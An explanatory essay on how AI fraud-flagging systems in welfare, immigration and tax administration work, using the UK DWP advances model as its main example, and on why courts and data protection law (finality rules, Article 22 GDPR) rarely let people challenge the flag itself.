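# When AI flags cases and humans decide: why the flag escapes review and how it could be audited

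## How a system that only flags cases works

A flagging system selects cases for human attention and leaves the decision to a person. An AI model scores each incoming benefit claim, visa application or tax return, and a rule picks out the cases that warrant a closer look. A reviewer examines those cases and takes or recommends the final decision, meaning the act with legal effect, such as refusing a payment. The person affected can usually appeal that decision, but the flag, the earlier output that singled out their case, is much harder to challenge, and many people never learn that there was one.

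The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a fairly well documented example. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, can ask for a repayable advance of up to their first estimated payment to cover bills until that payment arrives. DWP uses a machine learning model to pick out requests for an employee to look at before it pays the money. In October 2025 this was the only such model it had deployed, with four more in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

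### From claim data to decision

DWP described the model in *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a December 2025 entry in the public register where UK government bodies record their algorithmic tools. When a claimant requests an advance, the Universal Credit system sends data from the claim to the model in real time. The model is a classifier that DWP trained on past requests, using the characteristics of each claim and the outcome of the request. It estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent.

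Somebody has to choose the probability above which a request counts as high risk, and DWP does not give this threshold in the entry. Requests above it are referred to a DWP employee, who looks at whatever relevant information the department holds and approves or declines the advance. A claimant who is refused can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically mean that their Universal Credit claim fails, because DWP decides that separately.

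"Flagging system" here means the model together with its threshold and routing rules. The term covers more than the model because two offices could run the same model with different thresholds and send quite different numbers of people for examination.

The referral deliberately contains very little information for the reviewer. It includes no risk rating or sign that a model generated it, and DWP mixes the high-risk cases with control cases so that the reviewer cannot assume every file in the queue is suspect. These are sensible precautions against reviewers simply following the score.

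A human decides the requests that the system refers, but a request that no control stops can go through without anyone reading it. DWP says its "ultimate safeguard" is that a human always intervenes and decides, but elsewhere in the same entry it compares the payment times of flagged requests with those of requests "approved automatically".

### Savings, delays and withheld fields

In the 2024–25 financial year DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. The model's direct savings are small by comparison. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's permanent secretary, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that it had saved less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff refused. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculated that this was 2,300 refusals a year, under 0.2%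 of the annual number of advances. DWP did not answer a question about whether the savings had covered the cost of the model.

Schofield credited the department's wider set of controls with preventing far more fraud than the model caught directly. That may well be right, but it is hard to check. DWP's estimate of the losses went from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25, ranges that mostly overlap. The department also has no formal random enquiry programme to measure what share of advance requests is fraudulent, as Schofield acknowledged in his letter, quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

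*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a separate fairness assessment by DWP, reports how long payments were delayed. Requests that no fraud control stopped had a median delay of zero days, meaning the money went out on the day of the request. Requests that the model flagged and a reviewer then approved had a median delay of one day, the same as requests caught by DWP's other fraud controls. That delay is short, but it is a median, so at least half of these claimants waited a day or longer, and the figure doesn't show how long the longest waits were.

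DWP withheld 17 fields of its register entry under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects information whose release could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. The withheld fields include the model's name and version, its architecture, the datasets behind it, the arrangements for sharing data, and the frequency and scale of its use, which would have included the number of referrals. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, pointed out to Trendall that people can complain about an exemption under the Act and seek enforcement, but the register uses the same exemptions without providing a way to challenge them. Even so, DWP's entry is one of the few on the register about fraud. Only 11 of the 125 records mentioned fraud by February 2026, according to the committee findings reported in Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics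 to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*.

DWP has since sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The covering letter, listed as the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), is dated 10 July, and the committee published it on 3 September. The savings and delay figures given here predate it.

MPs who ask about flags do not always get figures. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP gave no figures and replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That reply is compatible with the advances model if DWP does not count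 a check before payment as a fraud investigation, or does not count a referral that passes through an employee as direct. Either definition would exclude the model's referrals from the answer.

In November 2026 the department was also testing an AI model to choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These reviews check whether people already on the benefit are getting the correct amount. DWP again says that AI will only help to select cases and that staff will make every decision, but researchers warned that the selection could put some claimants at a disadvantage. These reviews are on a much larger scale. By March 2025 around 6,000 staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims, with estimated savings of £581 million, according to Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*. These figures give an idea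 of how many people a model's flags could reach, though not of how well it would choose the claims.

### Adding scrutiny, ordering it and removing it

A high score from the advances model leads to a check that the claimant would otherwise have avoided. Several US states are buying systems with a similar function for SNAP, the federal food-stamp programme. The software scans applications for likely mistakes, including those caused by honest confusion over a difficult form, before benefits go out (Marketplace, *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors*, 2026). But states now face financial penalties if they make too many payment errors, which gives them a reason to prefer too many flags to too few, since the applicant bears most of the burden of an unnecessary check.

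Other systems rank cases. Every case is supposed to reach a reviewer eventually, and the score only sets the order. If the staff get through the whole queue, a low position only means a longer wait. Often the staff will not finish the queue, and the ranking then works like a flag with a moving threshold. If an office has 100,000 cases and time to examine 2,000, the 2,000th highest score becomes the cut-off. Whether a person is examined then depends partly on how many reviewers the office employs and how other people's cases score.

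Routing can also remove scrutiny, by letting low-scoring cases skip a check that used to apply to all. DWP once required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. The model and the department's other data-driven controls have mostly removed checks compared with that practice, though they have added some compared with paying every request. An agency can therefore choose the comparison that suits it and describe the same threshold as either adding or removing checks.

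Most people benefit from not being checked, but some miss a review that might have helped them. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* page explains that a Targeted Case Review can reveal that DWP is paying someone too little. If a model flags only likely overpayments, an underpaid claimant with a low score stays underpaid, with no new decision to appeal and no particular reason to suspect a problem.

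### What can happen before any final decision

Official descriptions of these systems dwell on the last step, where a human decides. A good deal can happen to a person before that.

Delay is the mildest consequence. In the advances model it is typically a day, but the people waiting have asked for the money because they cannot pay their bills. Suspension is far worse. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K told Big Issue that the charity sees people whose Universal Credit the review team has suspended, and that a suspension can last for months. Thunder thinks a suspension can be devastating whether a human or an AI system caused it. That seems right, and much of the harm comes from the review process and would remain if the model were removed.

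In the most serious account, a disabled woman said that DWP had destroyed her life by repeatedly reviewing her claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts (Disability News Service, *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit*, 2026). Her account is evidence of what repeated reviews can do to a person, whatever selected her claim. It is relevant to flagging systems because they select cases for review. A model that gives similar scores to similar circumstances will tend to pick the same people again, including people a reviewer has already cleared, unless someone builds in a rule against it.

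Intrusive questions are harder to attribute to a flag, because DWP asks them of every applicant. Amnesty International objects to how much sensitive information DWP demands, including bank statements and details of health, disability, housing and marital status. An applicant under review may have to go through such material again, this time under suspicion.

A flag may also outlast the case. If an agency keeps a note that it once referred someone for a fraud check, a later official may read the note as a warning even if the check found nothing. It is unclear how often this happens. DWP trains the advances model on the outcomes of past requests, so a mistaken refusal can also raise the scores of other people with similar claims.

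### A worked example

An example shows why so many of the people in this position have done nothing wrong. Suppose 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent. This 1% is the base rate, the share of all cases, flagged or not, that have the problem. Suppose also that the model flags 60% of the fraudulent claims and only 3% of the honest ones.

The system flags 600 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims and 2,970 (3%) of the 99,000 honest ones, so reviewers receive 3,570 cases. If they judge every case correctly, they confirm fraud in 600, a hit rate of 17%. The hit rate, which statisticians call precision, is the share of flagged cases in which the reviewer confirms the problem. The other 400 fraudulent claims are missed cases, and they are among the 96,430 claims that no reviewer opens.

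| Claims | Number | What happens | What the claimant can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, flagged | 600 | Reviewer refuses | The refusal |
| Honest, flagged | 2,970 | Reviewer approves after a check | Usually nothing |
| Fraudulent, not flagged | 400 | Payment without review | Nothing, and no wish to |
| Honest, not flagged | 96,030 | Payment without review | Nothing |

So five out of six flags land on honest people, although the model wrongly flags only 3 honest claims in 100. The cause is the base rate: honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, and a small slice of a very large group is bigger than a large slice of a small one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of problem cases that the system flags and *f* the share of clean cases that it flags,

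hit rate = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If *s* and *f* stay the same, the hit rate rises to 51% at a base rate of 5% and falls to 2% at a base rate of 0.1%. So a model that looks excellent in one office can look close to useless in another with a lower base rate.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting catches 40% of the fraudulent claims and flags 1% of the honest ones. Reviewers then get 1,390 cases, the hit rate rises to 29%, and only 990 honest people go through a check, but the system misses 600 fraudulent claims instead of 400. Which setting is better depends on how much an agency minds losing money compared with troubling honest claimants. Even when the setting is just a number in a configuration file, choosing it is a policy decision that statistics alone can't settle.

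DWP's main performance claim is that its model is 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent advances than a control sample. This is a ratio of two hit rates, and DWP gives neither of them in the fairness assessment. It describes the sample as a combination of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". With equal numbers of each, the ratio could not exceed two, so DWP presumably means the same fraction of each group, or else it reweighted the results. If the sample reflects the base rate, then at a base rate of 1% the model's hit rate is about 3%, and staff approve about 97 of every 100 requests it flags. At a base rate of 10%, the hit rate is 29%. The 7,000 refusals would then imply that the model flagged about 240,000 people over three years at the 1% base rate, or 24,000 at the 10% rate. DWP could resolve this uncertainty by releasing the number of referrals. In these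 figures, "fraudulent" means only that an employee refused the advance, since DWP counts each such refusal as a correct referral.

### What a person can contest

When a system only flags cases and a human decides them, the claimant can usually contest the final decision but can seldom contest the part that the flag played in it. A human decision to refuse a payment can ordinarily be appealed, and DWP writes of its advances model that payment decisions "can be appealed as standard, with no distinct process for the model".

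An appeal against a refusal considers whether the facts were right and whether the claimant met the conditions. It does not normally consider why the agency examined this claim and approved the previous one without examining it. A claimant who wanted to raise that question would first have to know about the flag, and under DWP's design even the employee who refused the advance does not know about it. This design protects the reviewer's independence, but it also means the employee cannot mention the model in the reasons for the refusal, the one document a claimant would take to an appeal. Selman told Trendall that people need to know when automated tools played some part in a decision about them, because otherwise they cannot exercise their rights.

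Someone whom the system flags and the reviewer clears usually has no adverse decision to appeal, because the claim was granted, even if the check took a long time or caused distress. In the worked example, 2,970 honest people go through a check. If reviewers wrongly refuse one in ten of them, 297 have a refusal they can appeal. The other 2,673 could complain about how staff handled the check, but that complaint would not cover the score that triggered it.

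## Why courts seldom review the flag

Courts usually decline to review a flag because it is a preparatory step, an official act that leads towards a decision but has no binding legal effect of its own. Most legal systems make people wait for the final decision before they sue, at which point they can also challenge the earlier steps. This is known as indirect review. Judges and legislators developed these rules largely around company investigations and licensing inquiries, where the target knew about the investigation and could expect a decision at the end. A flagged claimant often does not know about the flag and may never receive an adverse decision.

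### Final action in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act gives Americans a general right to challenge federal agencies in court, but mostly only over "final agency action". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court set out two requirements for finality. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a tentative or intermediate step does not qualify. It must also settle rights or obligations or have legal consequences. Hickman (2023) describes this test as the framework for finality today, although the Court presented it as a summary of existing law.

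An early step can pass the finality test. In *Bennett*, the Fish and Wildlife Service had written an opinion that an irrigation project run by another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, was likely to jeopardise two endangered species of fish. The Court treated the opinion as final because it finished the Service's own work and changed the legal position of the Bureau, which could lawfully harm the fish only if it followed the attached conditions. A flag normally does neither, because it starts an examination and leaves the reviewer free to approve the claim.

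The closest precedent is *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a formal complaint that the Commission had issued against eight oil companies in July 1973. The complaint stated that the Commission had "reason to believe" the companies were breaking competition law. Standard Oil of California argued that the Commission had no such reason. It said that politicians wanted an explanation for that year's gasoline shortages, and that the Commission had questioned three of the company's officers and seen none of its subpoenaed records before issuing the complaint. The company wanted a court to order the Commission to withdraw the complaint.

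The Court refused to consider the question at that stage. It called the complaint "a threshold determination that further inquiry is warranted", which could also define a flag. The company could contest the charges before an administrative law judge, then before the Commission and finally in court. Ruling more than seven years into the proceedings, the Court accepted that the company would bear a substantial burden in defending itself, but held that this burden differed in kind from the legal effects that make an action final.

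Most flags do less than that complaint, which named its targets, listed the charges and gave notice of a hearing. The D.C. Circuit (2003), a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge brought at an even earlier stage. A fire sprinkler manufacturer had sued the Consumer Product Safety Commission over an investigation, arguing that the Commission had already wrongly decided that the sprinkler heads were consumer products within its power. The court found no final action because the Commission had not issued a complaint.

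Courts do review some early determinations. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that landowners could challenge the Corps's formal finding that their land contained federally protected waters, even though the Corps had not yet refused them a permit. The opposite finding would have protected them from government enforcement for five years, so the adverse finding had the legal effect of denying them that protection. By the same logic, a flag that automatically suspended someone's benefit would be much easier to challenge than one that only sent the file to a reviewer, though the claimant would probably do better to challenge the suspension itself.

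### The rule in Europe and Australia

Eleven months after *Standard Oil*, the European Court of Justice reached much the same conclusion in *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of the European Communities* (1981). The European Commission had opened competition proceedings against IBM and sent it a statement of objections, the document that sets out the case a company has to answer. IBM asked the Court to annul both. A competitor that had joined the case on the Commission's side cited *Standard Oil*.

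The Court held that a person can challenge an act only if it has binding legal effects and brings about "a distinct change in his legal position". In a procedure with several stages, that is normally the final measure. An intermediate act qualifies only if it has those effects and also concludes a special procedure separate from the one leading to the main decision. IBM objected that the statement exposed it to a real risk of a fine. The Court called this risk "merely a consequence of fact", not a legal consequence that the statement was meant to produce. Delay, anxiety and closer scrutiny after a flag would probably also count as consequences of fact.

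These principles apply to challenges against EU institutions. National law governs a flag from a national tax or benefits office, and it often has a similar rule. In Germany, section 44a of the code of administrative court procedure (VwGO) lets people contest a procedural step only together with the decision on the substance. It exempts steps that an authority can enforce and steps against someone who is not a party to the proceedings. German courts also allow an early challenge in a few cases where waiting would irreversibly damage fundamental rights or the right to be heard.

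German case law describes these procedural steps as acts within proceedings that have already begun. A flag on a pending benefit application fits that description well, but a flag that picks out someone with no open case fits it less well. In the latter case, a lawyer might argue that section 44a does not apply, but would still need to identify a legal effect to challenge.

Article 6:3 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act (Awb) bars objections and appeals against decisions about how an authority prepares a decision, unless the preparatory decision directly affects the person's interests separately from the final decision. A lasting entry in a fraud register might meet that exception, but moving a file to another desk almost certainly would not.

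In Australia's leading case, *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v. Bond* (1990), the High Court considered which of the Tribunal's findings a court could review. The Tribunal had concluded that the businessman Alan Bond would not be found fit to hold a broadcasting licence, and that the licence-holding companies he controlled were therefore unfit too. Chief Justice Mason held that a court could review the finding about the companies because the legislation provided for it. The finding about Bond was only a step in the Tribunal's reasoning, so he could not challenge it separately, even though the finding about the companies depended on it. On this approach, a flag becomes more open to review if Parliament writes it into the statute as a determination the agency must make.

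The Australian legislation also allows review of "conduct" that leads up to a decision, including the holding of an investigation. Mason confined this review to the fairness of the procedure, which limits its promise as a way to challenge a flag. A claimant could perhaps object that an agency had picked cases in breach of a required procedure, but it would be much harder to object on this ground that the model was bad at predicting fraud.

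UK judicial review is more flexible. The court rules for England and Wales allow a claim about a "decision, action or failure to act" in the exercise of a public function, and do not require the act to be final. Judges can refuse permission if a claim is premature or the claimant has another adequate remedy, such as an appeal to a tribunal. But refusal is discretionary, so someone with a serious complaint about how a department selects cases has a realistic chance of a hearing before any final decision.

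### Why courts prefer to wait

There are good reasons for these rules. An agency that can finish its work may correct its own mistakes, and the dispute may disappear. In *Standard Oil*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that early review would be piecemeal, might prove unnecessary, and would delay a decision on whether the company had broken the law. It also noted that every company facing a complaint could argue that the Commission had lacked reason to believe it had violated the law. The European Court of Justice was concerned that it would have to rule on matters before the European Commission had taken a position on them. Mason, in *Bond*, feared that splitting administrative decisions into separately reviewable pieces would make government less efficient.

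In the IBM case, the European Commission also argued that if every procedural step were open to challenge, companies would have to contest each adverse step or accept being bound by it. Waiting until the procedure ends preserves their objections and saves them the cost of repeated litigation. Preserving objections would matter even more to a benefit claimant without a lawyer, who could otherwise lose an argument about the flag by missing a deadline.

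The number of people flagged strengthens the case. On the earlier estimates, the DWP advances model flagged between 24,000 and 240,000 people over three years. If one in a hundred of them sued, the courts would have between 240 and 2,400 extra cases, many about a delay of roughly a day. The claimants would want to know which features of their claims had raised the score, and disclosing those features could help future fraudulent applicants avoid them.

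A more basic objection to reviewing flags at all is that nobody has a general right not to be checked. A tax office may examine returns at random, and the honest people it picks have no complaint beyond how the inspectors treat them. On this view, a person selected by a mediocre model is no worse off than one selected by lottery, and errors should be corrected on appeal against the final decision. That seems right for a single short check with a fair reviewer. It is less convincing if the model repeatedly picks the same people, or picks them because of their nationality or something closely linked to it, since a lottery would spread the burden.

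### Discretion over whom to pursue

American agencies have a further defence, enforcement discretion, which is their freedom to decide which suspected violations to pursue. The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using certain drugs for lethal injections, and the agency refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal.

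In deciding whether to act, an agency has to weigh whether a violation has occurred, whether it would win and whether the money would be better spent elsewhere. The Court thought agencies were far better placed than judges to do this. It compared an agency's decision not to act to a prosecutor's decision not to indict. It also observed that an agency that refuses to act generally does not use coercive power over anyone's liberty or property.

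*Heckler* therefore applies most directly to the people a flagging system passes over. An underpaid claimant who would benefit from a review could not easily use the Act to make an agency select the case. *Heckler* applies less well to people the system picks, since a flag is a decision to act. The Court said that when an agency acts to enforce the law, its action "provides a focus for judicial review", but this remark offers little help to a flagged person because a flag usually comes before the agency has used any coercive power. The flagged person has a better argument than the prisoners had that the decision is not left to the agency's discretion, but may still lose because the flag is not a final action.

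Lawmakers can limit the presumption. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Congress could set an agency's priorities or restrict its power to choose among cases, and that courts could then hold the agency to those instructions. Its example was a statute requiring the Secretary of Labor to investigate complaints about union elections and to sue if there was probable cause of a violation. A law stating which characteristics a benefits model may use would give judges a similar standard to apply, though a challenger would still need a final action or another route into court. The Court left open how it would treat an agency's refusal to act that violated constitutional rights.

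### When the final decision does not expose the flag

Indirect review requires a final decision worth challenging, and someone whom the reviewer clears doesn't have one. The lower court in *Standard Oil* raised the problem that if the company won before the Commission, its complaint about how the case had started would become moot. The U.S. Supreme Court treated that possibility as a reason to wait, because one purpose of the rule is to make litigation unnecessary.

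Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, thought later review would be useless. If the Commission won, a court would hardly let the company off because the evidence had turned up only after the complaint was filed, and if the company won, there would be nothing left to review. He wrote that the company was "surely correct" in saying that "unless review is available now, meaningful review can never be had." But he thought Congress had never meant courts to review decisions to start proceedings at all.

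For a single large competition case, the majority's answer is reasonable, since a company that wins has most of what it wanted. In a system that flags thousands of people, the same answer keeps most of the mistaken flags out of court. In the earlier example, only 17% of the flagged claims were fraudulent. But if reviewers wrongly refuse one in ten of the honest claimants flagged, 600 of their 897 refusals, or 67%, are correct. Even if everyone refused appealed, a judge who saw only those cases would think the flagging system was far more accurate than it is.

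Other people receive an adverse decision but don't know about the flag. Legal Action Group's account of automated tools in UK government describes people who receive only the end product, such as a letter saying that officials are investigating their marriage, with no indication that automation played a part. The problem extends to tools that do not flag anyone. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion on two Home Office systems that summarise asylum interviews and search country information, reports an understanding that applicants do not learn that officials will use AI. In England and Wales, a claimant must normally seek judicial review promptly and within three months, and that period can easily pass before a person discovers that there was a flag.

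Asking for the file may not help. IBM asked the Commission for details of the internal decisions to open its case, and the Commission replied that it did not disclose them outside the institution. In *Cimenteries CBR SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1992), the European Court of First Instance held that refusing a company access to the whole file was a preparatory measure, so the company could challenge the refusal only in an action against the final decision. Someone who suspects they were flagged may therefore have to wait for the main decision before going to court over the documents that would confirm it.

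Some case files also don't contain the flag. Mason expected that a challenge to the final decision would expose "the processes by which it is made", which is a fair assumption when an official has written down each step. But DWP deliberately withholds the risk score from its reviewers, so the reasons for a refusal cannot refer to it. In *Standard Oil*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that an appeals court could order the Commission to take more evidence if the record was thin. But the company in that case knew exactly what it was looking for, whereas a claimant would have to ask for a score that nobody had mentioned.

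Finally, the decision may rest on good evidence even if the model selected people unfairly, as when a reviewer finds that one of them really did hide an income. The Court in *Standard Oil* expressly declined to say what should happen to an order backed by substantial evidence if the original complaint had lacked a proper basis. The European Court of Justice left it to later judges to decide whether an unlawful step had affected the legality of the final decision. In England and Wales, a statute generally requires judges to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct.

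A flagged claimant can reply to that last rule that, without the flag, nobody would have examined the claim and the department would have paid it. Judges may still be reluctant to order payment to someone who was not entitled to the money. The reply is much better suited to a challenge to how an agency chose its targets than to an appeal about entitlement.

### How challenges have gone

The best-known UK challenge succeeded without a judgment. From 2015 the Home Office used a streaming tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly by the applicant's nationality. Red applications received closer scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, brought a judicial review with the legal campaign group Foxglove. They argued that the tool discriminated unlawfully and that its ratings were self-reinforcing, because refusals of people from one country became a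 reason to treat later applicants from that country as risky.

In August 2020, before the hearing, the Home Office withdrew the tool and promised to redesign the process, though it did not accept the allegations. The claimants got most of what they wanted by challenging the streaming process, without having to overturn any individual refusal. But because of the withdrawal, no court ruled on whether the tool had been lawful, so the next claimant had no ruling to cite.

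The Public Law Project had more difficulty getting information about another Home Office system, which selects planned marriages to investigate as possible shams. Legal Action Group reports that the charity made and pursued several freedom of information requests between 2020 and 2022. An equality impact assessment, the department's analysis of how the tool might affect different groups, showed that it used eight criteria. The department revealed only two, the age difference between the couple and their shared travel arrangements, and blacked out the rest.

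One response, which came nearly eight months after the charity asked for an internal review, disclosed that the tool was a random forest, a machine learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. The response also showed that bias in the historical training data was a continuing concern. The assessment seemed to indicate that staff did not manually review every case the tool rated red before an investigation began.

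By early 2023, when the charity wrote to the Home Office to prepare for possible legal action, part of this information was out of date. The tool now used six criteria, and it was unclear whether the age and travel criteria were among them. The department said that manual review of every red case had been mandatory since at least the end of 2021, which is an improvement if staff do it properly. But the charity had spent much of its time investigating a process that had already changed, and the Home Office had not told it when or why the criteria changed.

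In Canada, a challenge did reach judgment, and the applicant lost. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian businessman challenged an immigration officer's refusal to grant him a work permit. He objected to the officer's use of Chinook, a tool that displays information from applications to help staff process them faster. Canada's immigration department says Chinook contains no AI, but the Federal Court accepted for the purposes of the case that AI had helped assemble the material. The court found that an officer had made the decision, and held that it had to judge whether the decision was reasonable on the record, whether or not AI was used.

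The *Haghshenas* approach makes sense for deciding a single refusal, because a well-supported decision does not become unreasonable just because software arranged the documents. But the record and the reasons may reveal very little about how an application was selected for more scrutiny than others. If courts apply the same approach to a true flagging system, an applicant could show that the selection was poor and still lose because the officer gave adequate reasons.

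### Challenging the system instead of the decision

A claimant can avoid some of these problems by challenging the system as a whole. The Court of Appeal in England allowed such a challenge in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), which concerned software that compared passers-by caught on camera with a police watchlist. The software flagged possible matches, and an officer checked each one before anyone intervened. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had not been stopped or identified as a match, but he could sue because the cameras had probably scanned his face, which interfered with his right to privacy.

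He won, in part because police policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required. The force argued that an officer reviewed each match, but the court found this insufficient because the duty concerned how the force had assessed the system, and officers make mistakes too. This is probably the most useful ruling for anyone contesting a flagging system in the UK, because the claimant did not have to show that the system had led to a wrong decision about him, or even that it had flagged him.

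Open Rights Group's opinion cites *Bridges* among the cases that test how well existing law controls government technology. It lists the Equality Act, the Human Rights Act, data protection rules and general public law as possible grounds for a challenge. It also recommends measuring departments against the government's AI Playbook, which calls for meaningful human control and openness about AI. The Playbook is guidance, so a breach would not automatically make a system unlawful, but according to the opinion, it is likely to influence how courts interpret the binding rules. Article 22 of the GDPR may offer a further ground, since the EU's top court held in *SCHUFA* that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision under that article.

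Challenging a whole system is harder in the United States. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, points out that the requirement that an agency's action have legal consequences seems to stop courts from reviewing non-binding rules before the agency enforces them. An internal instruction to examine every claim scoring above 0.8 would often look like such a rule, because it determines what staff do without changing what any claimant owes or is entitled to receive.

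### Discrimination and unlawful evidence

Discrimination law applies more directly to selection, because unequal treatment can be unlawful even if every final decision is correct. If an agency checks people more often because of their ethnicity, it disadvantages them even if each check ends well. But this is hard to prove. A claimant who alleges indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage, usually needs figures for the people the system did not flag as well as for those it did. The requirement is strict for American criminal defendants who allege racially selective prosecution. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that before these defendants can obtain the government's records, they must produce some evidence that prosecutors did not prosecute similar people of another race.

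The Netherlands has gone furthest in overturning decisions because the selection that led to them was unlawful. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gave more money to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk profile to help choose whom to check for false addresses. The profile gave higher scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those living close to their parents. Staff then selected students for checks, which could include a home visit, and DUO reclaimed money and imposed fines where it concluded that a student had lied.

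None of the criteria mentioned ethnicity, but students with a migration background were more likely to have the characteristics that raised the score. Journalists reported in 2023 that these students were heavily overrepresented among those accused, and the minister stopped use of the profile. After an outside investigation, the government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. In November 2024 it set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students. It reasoned that because the selection was discriminatory, DUO should not have used the evidence from the checks. Eligibility for compensation depended on how DUO had selected the students, who did not have to prove the finding against them was wrong.

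The government's reasoning drew on a rule that the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for social security and student grants, applies to unlawfully obtained evidence. The Tribunal excludes such evidence only when the way an authority obtained it falls so far short of what people can expect of a properly acting government that any use of it would be unacceptable. For instance, it has disregarded the results of home visits when officials had no reasonable ground for the visit and did not obtain the resident's informed consent.

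The Dutch Supreme Court applied a similar idea to tax in December 2021. It held that a correction to a tax return does not fail merely because risk selection led the inspector to it, but that it may fail if the selection violated a fundamental right, such as the ban on discrimination by origin. One possible answer to the question that *Standard Oil* left open is therefore that courts can overturn a decision based on sound evidence if the agency found that evidence because of a sufficiently serious wrong in how it selected the case.

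Exclusion lets some people who broke the rules keep their money, so judges understandably reserve it for serious violations. Mere inaccuracy in a model would not be serious enough. Exclusion also does nothing for students whom DUO checked and cleared, since they had no fine or repayment to reverse. It also depends on somebody discovering the pattern. DUO had used its profile for about eleven years before the journalists published their findings, and a student who appealed alone during that time would have had little chance of showing that the selection was discriminatory.

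## When a flag counts as an automated decision

Data protection law may offer a way around the rule that people must wait for a final decision before bringing a challenge. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions made without human involvement. If a flag is such a decision, a public body will usually need specific legal authority to use it, and the person can ask for an explanation and challenge the flag itself. Whether an ordinary flag qualifies is unsettled and probably depends on how much happens to the person before a reviewer decides.

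### The conditions of Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved, the Court held that the article applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant.

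The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly. It relied on recital 71, a passage in the preamble that helps courts interpret Article 22. Recital 71 states that a decision "may include a measure". Its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. An act can therefore be a decision without changing anyone's legal position, which makes the article potentially much wider than the rules on preparatory steps.

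Most flagging systems seem to escape Article 22 because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a reviewer reads the file and is free to approve the claim, a refusal does not rest on automated processing alone. An agency can then argue that the article does not apply, however much the model influenced which files the reviewer saw.

A refusal of benefits clearly has legal effects, but the phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. In guidelines adopted in 2018, EU data protection regulators consider whether a decision significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Losing several months' income would meet that description, while a wait of a few hours would not.

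If all three conditions are met, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The Court called this a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, and this helps people who don't know that a system flagged them. A public body will normally need the exception for legal authorisation, and recital 71 mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as a purpose that such a law may serve. The law must also provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

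### Complications in multi-stage processes

These conditions are easiest to apply when a single step determines the result. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identifies five complications that arise when several automated and human steps affect the same person.

A process can have adequate human input overall while some people's cases get none. Suppose a lender's staff read every borderline application, but its software refuses the lowest-scoring 5% outright. The lender could truthfully say that its staff are closely involved in lending decisions, even though software alone decided that 5%.

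It can also be unclear which step counts as the decision. Suppose a tool rates a visa application red, a rule sends all red applications for extra checks, and an officer later refuses this one. A court could treat any of these three steps as the decision, and only the refusal involves a human.

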